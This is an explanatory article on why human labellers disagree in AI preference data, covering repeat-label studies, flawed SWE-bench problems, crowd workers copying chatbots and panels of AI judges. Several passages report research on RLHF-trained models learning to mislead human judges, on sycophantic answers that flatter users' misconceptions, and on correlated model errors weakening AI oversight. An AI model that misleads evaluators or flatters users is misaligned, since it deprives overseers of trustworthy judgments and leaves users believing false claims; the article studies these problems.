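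Selecting the labellers doesn't remove disagreement either. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), the researchers kept six reviewers after a selection round. These reviewers gave the same rating to an AI system's behaviour 69% of the time, or 76% when neighbouring ratings counted as matches.

### Why three labels can't settle the matter

Suppose a developer collects three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons, and 480 of them split two to one. Perhaps every comparison has a right answer and each labeller misses it 20% of the time. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but on each comparison 20% of people prefer the less popular answer. Both explanations predict 480 splits, so the developer can't tell from the votes which is true.

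*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports this problem in HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers think people differ on where offensive becomes hateful.

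To check for carelessness, they compared the words each worker had highlighted to justify a label. The average overlap was 0.59 between workers who chose different labels and 0.57 between workers who chose the same label, where 1 means identical highlighting. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. This is decent evidence that the workers had read the posts, but a worker can highlight the right words and then click on the wrong label. The researchers accept that, with three labels per post, a two-to-one split could mean one person misread the post.

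They also trained three classifiers, one on majority labels, one on vote shares and one on each worker's own labels. All three matched the majority label on at least 80% of unanimous posts but on only 55–58% of disputed ones. The researchers say majority voting hides a real conflict of values. But the same drop would appear if many of the two-to-one majorities were wrong, because no classifier can predict random errors.

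### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same person the same question again helps to separate mistakes from preferences, because people are unlikely to make the same mistake twice and most preferences don't change in two weeks. Few researchers do this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that reported how consistent individual labellers were, in a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers.

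They then had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts covered four tasks, and earlier labellers had disagreed about every text. People repeated their own answer 74% of the time and agreed with each other 67% of the time. On the yes-or-no task of judging whether a text was offensive, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%.

These two figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much disagreement came from inconsistency. Write r for how often people contradict themselves, and d for how often two people's usual answers differ. If everyone strays from their usual answer equally often, then

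disagreement between people = r + d × (1 − 2r)

Two people with the same usual answer disagree when exactly one of them departs from it, which happens as often as one person contradicts themselves. If their usual answers differ, they agree when exactly one of them departs from their own. Here people contradict themselves 25.6% of the time (r) and disagree with each other 31.7% of the time, so their usual answers differ on about 12.5% of the texts (d). That is how often these labellers would have disagreed if they had always given their usual answer.

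A much larger dataset points the other way. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled toxic or not, with 100,696 repeat labels. In the group of comments where 55–60% of labels matched the majority, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time. This implies that 17.6% of labels differed from the labeller's usual answer. If 60% of the labels on a comment say "toxic", the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic" is therefore

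(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 65%

So removing the inconsistency turns a 60–40 split into 65–35, and most of the minority remains. Across all the comments that a majority called toxic, 29% of labels differed from the majority's before the correction and 23% after.

Timing may explain part of the difference between these studies. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people became less consistent as the time between labels grew, and the toxicity labellers may have seen their repeats sooner. The 200 texts were also unusually contentious. Neither study used chatbot comparisons, so neither result gives a figure for RLHF.

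For chatbot comparisons, the best evidence is still the small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", but these figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and moving from "slightly better" to that option presumably counted as a change, though it is hardly a reversal. The experiment can't measure how much people differed from each other, because the chatbot answers drew on each participant's own memories, so no two people judged the same pair.

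*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, another 2026 study, had people rate how similar two AI answers were. Individuals gave stable ratings when they saw a pair again much later with the order reversed, but agreement between people was only 0.37 for overall similarity, on a scale like kappa's. They evidently had different ideas of what makes two answers similar.

Even when a labeller changes an answer, carelessness isn't always the reason. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a member of the community depicted in the images rated some of them again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. The researchers looked at the images whose ratings had changed and concluded that the labeller had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. If so, the second ratings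 are probably better than the first, and averaging the two would retain some of the effects of the labeller's inexperience.

A stable answer is not always right either. A labeller who believes the story about green mucus will choose the same wrong answer every time. When Gordon and colleagues applied their correction to 10,000 small photographs of things such as cats and cars, the share of dissenting labels fell only from 9.9% to 8.9%, although most of the pictures presumably have a right answer. They had no repeat labels for these pictures, so they estimated consistency from patterns in the data.

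### What large panels add

We can't tell error from differences in taste from a single comparison, whether the panel has three people or a hundred. A panel of a hundred will split about 80–20 whether a fifth of the labels are slips or a fifth of the people have a different taste. A large panel becomes more informative when the same people label many items, because people with similar tastes will tend to disagree with the majority on the same ones.

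For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 labellers for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed a great deal. Some groups agreed among themselves more than others did, and Latine labellers agreed the most on one measure. Higher agreement within a group could reflect a shared view of safety, or more careful labelling.

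The way the researchers combined the answers probably added some noise. Each person answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" was enough to count the conversation as unsafe. Someone who clicked "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions would call about 15% of safe conversations unsafe.

The panel's majority differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on only 4% it was the reverse. Random slips can hardly explain this, since 104 votes should outweigh them on all but the closest questions, and slips wouldn't mostly go in one direction. Either the panel had a more relaxed standard than the experts or most of its members missed the same problems. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still can't reliably separate sincere beliefs from errors.

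*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that, like Dawid and Skene's method, estimates how competent each labeller is, but allows different groups to have different right answers. It doesn't mark down a labeller as careless for disagreeing with the majority if the rest of their group disagrees in the same way. In tests on simulated and real data, the model recovered the groups' separate answers. On a factual question, though, it could treat a misconception common in one group as a legitimate difference.

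### Sorting disagreements by cause

Another approach is to read the disputed answers and work out why people disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, researchers studied 100 disputed pairs from each of two datasets and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset by cause. Their kappas were just under 0.6, so they disagreed about the cause in some cases. The table lists the main causes.

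| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A vague request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not labellers' errors.

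That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The last row counts mistakes in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, which some labellers may have missed or thought unimportant. No row counts misclicks. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a sensible reason to disagree will usually find one, even if the disagreement came from a slip. The study also left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where labellers may be least consistent. The study does show that plausible differences in taste are common, and that up to a quarter of the disputed pairs involved a mistake that an expert could look for.

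The people who gave the labels can better explain them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, labellers reviewed and sorted their disagreements, which resolved many of them. They had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and counted different answers as agreement when both were correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different but reasonable readings of the comment. This could understate the errors, because people may prefer to call a mistake an interpretation.

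### Answers with no preference behind them

The calculations with repeat labels assume that each person has a usual answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labellers don't have one. That would violate one of their conditions for combining labels, that people hold stable views.

The idea of a "non-attitude" comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often barely related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered because someone had asked. Other people form a preference on the spot, so their answer depends on what they notice at the time. For example, a labeller asked about a chatbot's neutral reply to a political question may think it balanced one day and evasive the next.

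In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had given a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion. They classified 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

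The 57% is a share of the inconsistent scores only, so it doesn't mean that most labels lack a preference. The classification also depended on what the labeller was judging. The researchers classed every inconsistent score for a generic exchange as a non-attitude, but a careless labeller who had an opinion could have given the same scores.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts that differ only in wording, and people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version.

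This inconsistency didn't average out. The more consistent half of the labellers gave harm scores 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the gap may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency wasn't simply inattention, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. They don't yet know whether removing or downweighting inconsistent labellers would produce better reward models.

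A third explanation for a split vote is non-attitudes, where labellers have no preference between the answers. These labellers can't choose wrongly, and asking ten more like them would only produce another random result. HelpSteer2-Preference may have encouraged such votes by leaving out a "both equally good" option. Wang and colleagues left it out deliberately so that labellers would look harder for small differences, but a forced choice doesn't show which labellers looked hard and found none.

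### What a dataset would have to record

Before treating disagreement as a sign of error, a developer needs to know who gave each label and how often that person gives the same label when asked again. A developer who can collect 30,000 labels could have people repeat 1,000 of their own comparisons. This would use about 3% of the labels and measure people's consistency to within three percentage points.

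To find individual errors, a developer could ask outvoted labellers to judge the same pair again later, without showing them the vote. This requires one extra label per disputed pair. Suppose 50 of 100 outvoted labels are slips, 50 are settled minority views, and people stray from their usual answer 10% of the time. On the second attempt, 45 of the people who slipped and five of those with settled views would switch to the majority's answer, so nine in ten switches would come from slips. People with no preference would switch about half the time, so the result would be less clear if there were many of them.

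The developer would still need reasons from those who didn't switch. Labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference are already asked to explain each comparison in 10 to 50 words. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied people who judged whether one sentence followed from another, and found that those who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to choose the same label. Different reasons can therefore show where two people's thinking diverged. But labellers write these explanations after choosing, and someone who clicked on the wrong answer may still write a good defence of it.

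Facts and tastes also need separate questions, as Coyne recommends, because people can agree on one and not on the other. In *PairPref* (2026), two people agreed 99% of the time on whether a user's stated preference was relevant to a new request, but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies only 62% of the time. But matching a whole set is harder than matching one yes-or-no answer. If each request had four replies and the two people agreed on each one 89% of the time, they would match on the whole set only about 63% of the time.

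*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) found a similar difference within individuals. Two experts, one Italian and one German, labelled errors in AI-written video descriptions for blind viewers, and later relabelled some of the descriptions. Their agreement with their own earlier labels, measured by kappa, was 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical wording. For whether a description lacked context, kappa was 0.04, hardly better than chance.

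People can give unreliable answers even to factual questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged criticisms of research papers made by human and AI reviewers. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same for both, at 0.28 and 0.31. The scientists thought most of the criticisms were correct, so they would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance. A developer looking for false claims in chatbot answers could have the same problem if most answers contain none.

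In the example of the person with a cold, suppose an outvoted labeller chooses the curt answer again. If they write that antibiotics don't work on viruses, a doctor should check the pair of answers. If they write that the other answer is too long, the developer can record the disagreement as a difference in taste.

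## Whether people judging AI work make the same mistakes

Asking outvoted labellers for their reasons can't reveal errors in items on which everyone agrees. The closest modern parallel to three labels per image is SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI systems fix software bugs. Three reviewers approved every problem in it, yet a later audit found that at least 16% were flawed. Experiments with AI-written answers also suggest that people make some of the same mistakes, though how often depends on who is judging and what they can check.

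### Three reviewers for each coding problem

SWE-bench consists of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets the code and a description of the bug, and has to write a fix. To be accepted, the fix must pass hidden tests from the programmers who originally fixed the bug. A problem is unfair if the description is too vague or correct fixes fail the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of these problems. Three developers independently scored each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was, and again for how unfair its tests were. OpenAI dropped a problem if even one developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest.

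This rule is much stricter than a majority vote. Suppose each reviewer independently notices 80% of flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of sound problems. If one objection is enough to reject a problem, only 0.8% of flawed problems get through, compared with 10.4% under a majority vote. But the rule also rejects 27% of sound problems, compared with 2.8%. OpenAI accepted that loss because it wanted to be confident in the problems it kept.

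OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because problems that a good model keeps failing are more likely to be flawed. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 16.4% of the full set has serious flaws.

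In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) of the research group Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the test's problems were flawed. They checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the full set, and a similar allowance for problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They expected a low rate mainly because three people had already screened every problem. Epoch AI's web page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed" but still cites the 5–10% estimate.

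OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on whether the three reviewers missed flaws independently. The screening left 31.7% of the problems. If 16.4% of those were flawed, all three reviewers had missed a flaw in about 5.2% of the original problems. OpenAI removed the other 68.3%, so at most 73.5% of the original problems were flawed, and at least 7% of the flawed ones got past all three reviewers. If the reviewers missed flaws independently and at the same rate, each missed at least 41% of them, since 0.41³ is about 0.07.

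The reviewers may have missed flaws because they didn't know the projects well, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that flaws are easy to miss. The engineers in 2026 may also have applied a stricter standard. But it seems more likely that some flaws were hard for anyone to spot by reading. OpenAI published the individual reviews, so someone could test this directly.

### Flaws that appeared when models tried the problems

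A reviewer judging whether a test would reject correct fixes has to imagine fixes that nobody has written. In one SWE-bench problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The programmer who originally made the change wrote a new function called "get_annotation", and the tests require a function with that name, but the problem description doesn't mention it. A reviewer can see the name in the tests but may not realise that another programmer would solve the problem without it.

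In another case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and then failed because of the other two.

If a model attempts a task 64 times and many of the attempts do what the description asks but fail the same test, the test is probably at fault, even if no reviewer noticed. Experts can similarly look for ImageNet's remaining errors by reviewing the pictures that programs get wrong.

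Success is less informative, because a model may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the project's release notes. Some of the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably could be flawed too, which is another reason to treat 16.4% as a minimum.

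OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for 731 problems and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged problems. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This group found 200 broken problems. In the second, five engineers reviewed each problem, and they found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

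The engineers formed their own opinion before they read the filter's analysis, but they could use it afterwards, so their final labels weren't entirely independent of it. Neither group reviewed the other 445 problems. The engineers also reported tests that accept incomplete fixes more often than the agents did (9.4% of all problems against 4.1%). An incomplete fix that passes such a test looks like a success, so no failure draws attention to the flaw in the test.

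People can check code by running it, but a comparison of two chatbot answers rarely comes with a test. Researchers who want to know whether people make the same mistakes therefore have to use questions with known answers.

### Wrong answers that most judges accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

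Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF. They trained the story model twice, once with a reward model made for this task and once with a general one built from public chatbot comparisons. People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers. The last two columns show how often a majority of three people would accept them if all wrong answers were equally convincing and each person judged independently.

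| Task | One judge, before RLHF | One judge, after | Majority of three, before | Majority of three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41% | 65% | 37% | 72% |
| Stories, general reward | 47% | 70% | 45% | 79% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% | 21% | 47% |

Before training, a majority vote would have caught more wrong answers than a single judge. After training, it would have caught fewer wrong answers about stories than a single judge, because more than half of the judgments were wrong. For programs, the vote would have made almost no difference.

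Error rates rose for 71% of the judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on the programs, so a few gullible people can't account for the change. The programs also show how people can come to share a mistake. In a pilot, judges wrote two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Afterwards, some of its broken programs passed every test the judges wrote, and a second judge who wrote similar tests would have approved them too.

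The experiment is weaker evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include the story. So the trained model often couldn't find the right answer, and its training rewarded answers only for sounding right.

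Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model hadn't improved. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the other two models. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

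In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in RLHF software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real labellers don't have time to check long documents. The first point is true of some small projects, but a company that wanted correct answers would be unlikely to train a model on stories it couldn't read. The paper therefore provides little evidence of how often RLHF produces misleading answers. But the judges did have the whole story, and most of them became less accurate when the arguments improved, a result that doesn't depend on how the arguments were produced.

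### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether labellers reward it. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that sugar makes children hyperactive. For each, they had a language model write one answer that corrected the user and another that argued convincingly for the misconception. Five crowd workers compared each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons.

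People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. A reward model that Anthropic trained partly on human comparisons behaved similarly. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was only a short "I don't think that's right", it scored the false one higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. Chatbot users might reasonably want more than a bare denial, and a reward model might reasonably score one low, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence about truthfulness than it seems.

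The test was hard for the labellers. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and the false answers were the best of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to deceive. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. But the labellers had no stake in these beliefs, which were held by an imaginary user. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the labellers more reliable, and they suggest that combining more people's preferences could help.

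"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for sycophancy in 15,000 ordinary comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. A language model described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and the paper then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

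*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta, suggests the bias is narrower than that. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments matched people's on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, for example, these figures were 35.5% and 24.9% of pairs, a gap of 10.6 points.

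| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The last row is the worrying one, and it varies greatly between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own questions, so someone with a mistaken view of a quarrel may be choosing between an answer that supports them and one that doesn't. The HH-RLHF labels came from crowd workers who imagined themselves as the user. Community Alignment used labellers from five countries to study different values.

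Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends partly on who is asked and how. The datasets also contain different claims and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labellers. Still, it suggests that a developer who has three labels from people who all share the user's view should, as an easy precaution, get the next one from someone who doesn't.

### Answers that sound confident

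People can also miss the same mistake because of how an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave chatbots hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowd workers on Prolific, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers used the most common of four labels for each answer and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

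| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to labellers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but labellers reported the fewest in them. The researchers knew what they were testing and weren't neutral judges, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that to explain. Inattention doesn't explain it well either, because labellers in an earlier experiment with a similar set-up caught more than 97% of the answers that belonged to a different question.

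Taking the most common label probably hid some errors that individual labellers had found. Suppose each person notices a factual error 20% of the time, independently of the others. If four people check an answer and a tie counts as half, taking the most common label catches only about 10% of the errors. Under OpenAI's rule for coding problems, where one objection is enough, the same four people would catch 59%. They would also raise more false alarms, but an expert could check those. A majority vote is therefore a poor way to decide whether an answer contains a false claim when most people miss most errors.

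That wouldn't remove the effect of tone, which made everyone less likely to object. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive people thought an answer was and how highly other people rated its quality. Good answers may tend to sound more assertive. But if tone itself raises the ratings, a reward model will learn to score confident answers higher even when they are wrong.

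### Labellers who ask the same chatbot

If all three labellers paste the question into the same chatbot, the developer is paying for three labels that aren't independent. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a classifier run on the summaries.

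A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put AI use among crowd workers at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved that rate. The AI-assisted summaries were good, but they resembled each other more than independent labels should.

More recent estimates of how many crowd workers use AI vary widely. In surveys of 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) is more reassuring, but it also reports that researchers routinely approve such submissions.

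Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI use, and about a third of those 44 had noticed it because different workers gave very similar answers. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

All these figures are for written answers, so they don't measure how often people ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. That would be harder to detect because a click leaves no text to examine, but it may be less common, since clicking is already quick. Written answers are also becoming harder to check. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily recognised simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against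 AI agents that imitated a whole respondent. A method that combined several behavioural clues did better.

Copying a good chatbot makes each label more accurate while making the votes less useful. Suppose that labellers are right 80% of the time by themselves and a chatbot is right 90% of the time. Some labellers copy its answer and the rest make independent mistakes. With three labels on each of 1,000 questions, the results are:

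| Labellers who copy the chatbot | Single labels wrong | Majority votes wrong | Questions on which all three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10.4% | 8 |
| One in three | 17% | 8.9% | 12 |
| Four in five | 12% | 9.7% | 59 |

The individual labels in the last row are the most accurate in the table, but voting reduces their error rate only from 12% to 9.7%. An expert who checks only the split votes would leave 59 wrong labels instead of 8. In the earlier formula, copying lowers the effective number of votes.

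Most quality checks would favour labellers who copy their answers from a chatbot. These labellers agree with each other, so agreement rates go up and a method like Dawid and Skene's would rate them as more reliable. They would also do well on gold questions, which have clear answers that a chatbot usually gets right. A developer could ask labellers to explain their choices and look for explanations that are too alike, or pay for fewer labels from people whose work it can supervise. Either would be better than buying a fourth label from the same website, which may not be an independent opinion.

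## Whether AI models can supply the extra labels

Some labellers already ask a chatbot which answer to choose. A developer could collect labels from models directly and keep them separate from the human ones. A language model can compare two answers for far less than the few dollars a human comparison costs, so every comparison could have a second and third label. The developer could then send a human label to a reviewer whenever a model's label differs from it. Models find many mistakes that people miss. But they tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

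### What GPT-4o found in ImageNet's corrected labels

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with unusually careful human labellers. The group, which later produced ReImageNet, had relabelled the validation pictures from 625 categories. On 2,972 pictures, its trained labellers had rejected ImageNet's label and chosen others. The group then had labellers review all of these pictures again, showing them four suggestions for each in random order without naming the sources: ImageNet's label, the group's own new labels, GPT-4o's answer and that of another model, SigLIP 2.

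GPT-4o's answer conflicted with the group's labels on about half of the pictures. The published totals imply that labellers settled these conflicts as follows:

| Decision | Pictures with one new label (about 990) | Pictures with several new labels (about 530) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the group's labels with GPT-4o's | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept some or all of the group's labels and added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
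| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Labellers accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with the group's, on 52.6% of the first set and 49.5% of the second. They weren't told which answer came from where, so they can't simply have deferred to the AI. But these were hard cases, less than a tenth of the pictures the group had relabelled, so these rates don't apply to ordinary pictures.

Volkov and colleagues describe the other half as cases where the labellers were right and the model was wrong, but the labellers did less well than that in the table. Where the group had chosen a single label, that label was kept only about half the time, either alone or together with GPT-4o's, and in 16.5% of cases neither answer was kept. Still, a developer who had automatically replaced the group's label with GPT-4o's would have been wrong on nearly half of these pictures.

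The second decisions may contain errors too. A label that nobody would have thought of can look convincing in a list of four, as "American Staffordshire terrier" did to ImageNet's original workers. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model predictions may influence labellers, but they are using the predictions in ReImageNet's current round of checking, where labellers can ignore them. They conclude that people and models do better together than either does alone. This is plausible, but the case study had no independent set of correct labels to test it against.

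### Models that explain what is wrong

A model can also point to a specific mistake, which gives a reviewer something to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

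The more relevant result for human feedback is that the critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless" and that nobody would have had a reason to check again. Most of these tasks didn't involve code, the subject the critics had trained on.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. When people worked with a critic, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so in this experiment people helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. That is easier when the model gives a reason the reviewer can look up, such as that antibiotics don't work on viruses, instead of only voting for answer A.

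### How many votes a panel of models is worth

Another way to reduce false alarms is to ask several models and act only when most of them agree, but this works well only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure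 of similarity.

Researchers have since used the formula for correlated opinions to calculate how many independent votes a panel of AI judges (models that give labels) is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how one sentence related to another in 1,000 pairs, and used the answer most of 100 people had given as the reference. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

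On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Weighting the votes by Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though a developer would need some trusted labels to know which member was best. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

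Some panels do better than their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels on online shopping data, and the panel beat every one of them, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a different model therefore helped more than giving the same model a new prompt.

Hossain and colleagues tested both small open models and leading commercial ones on 400 pairs of chatbot answers with known preferences:

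| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Google models | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

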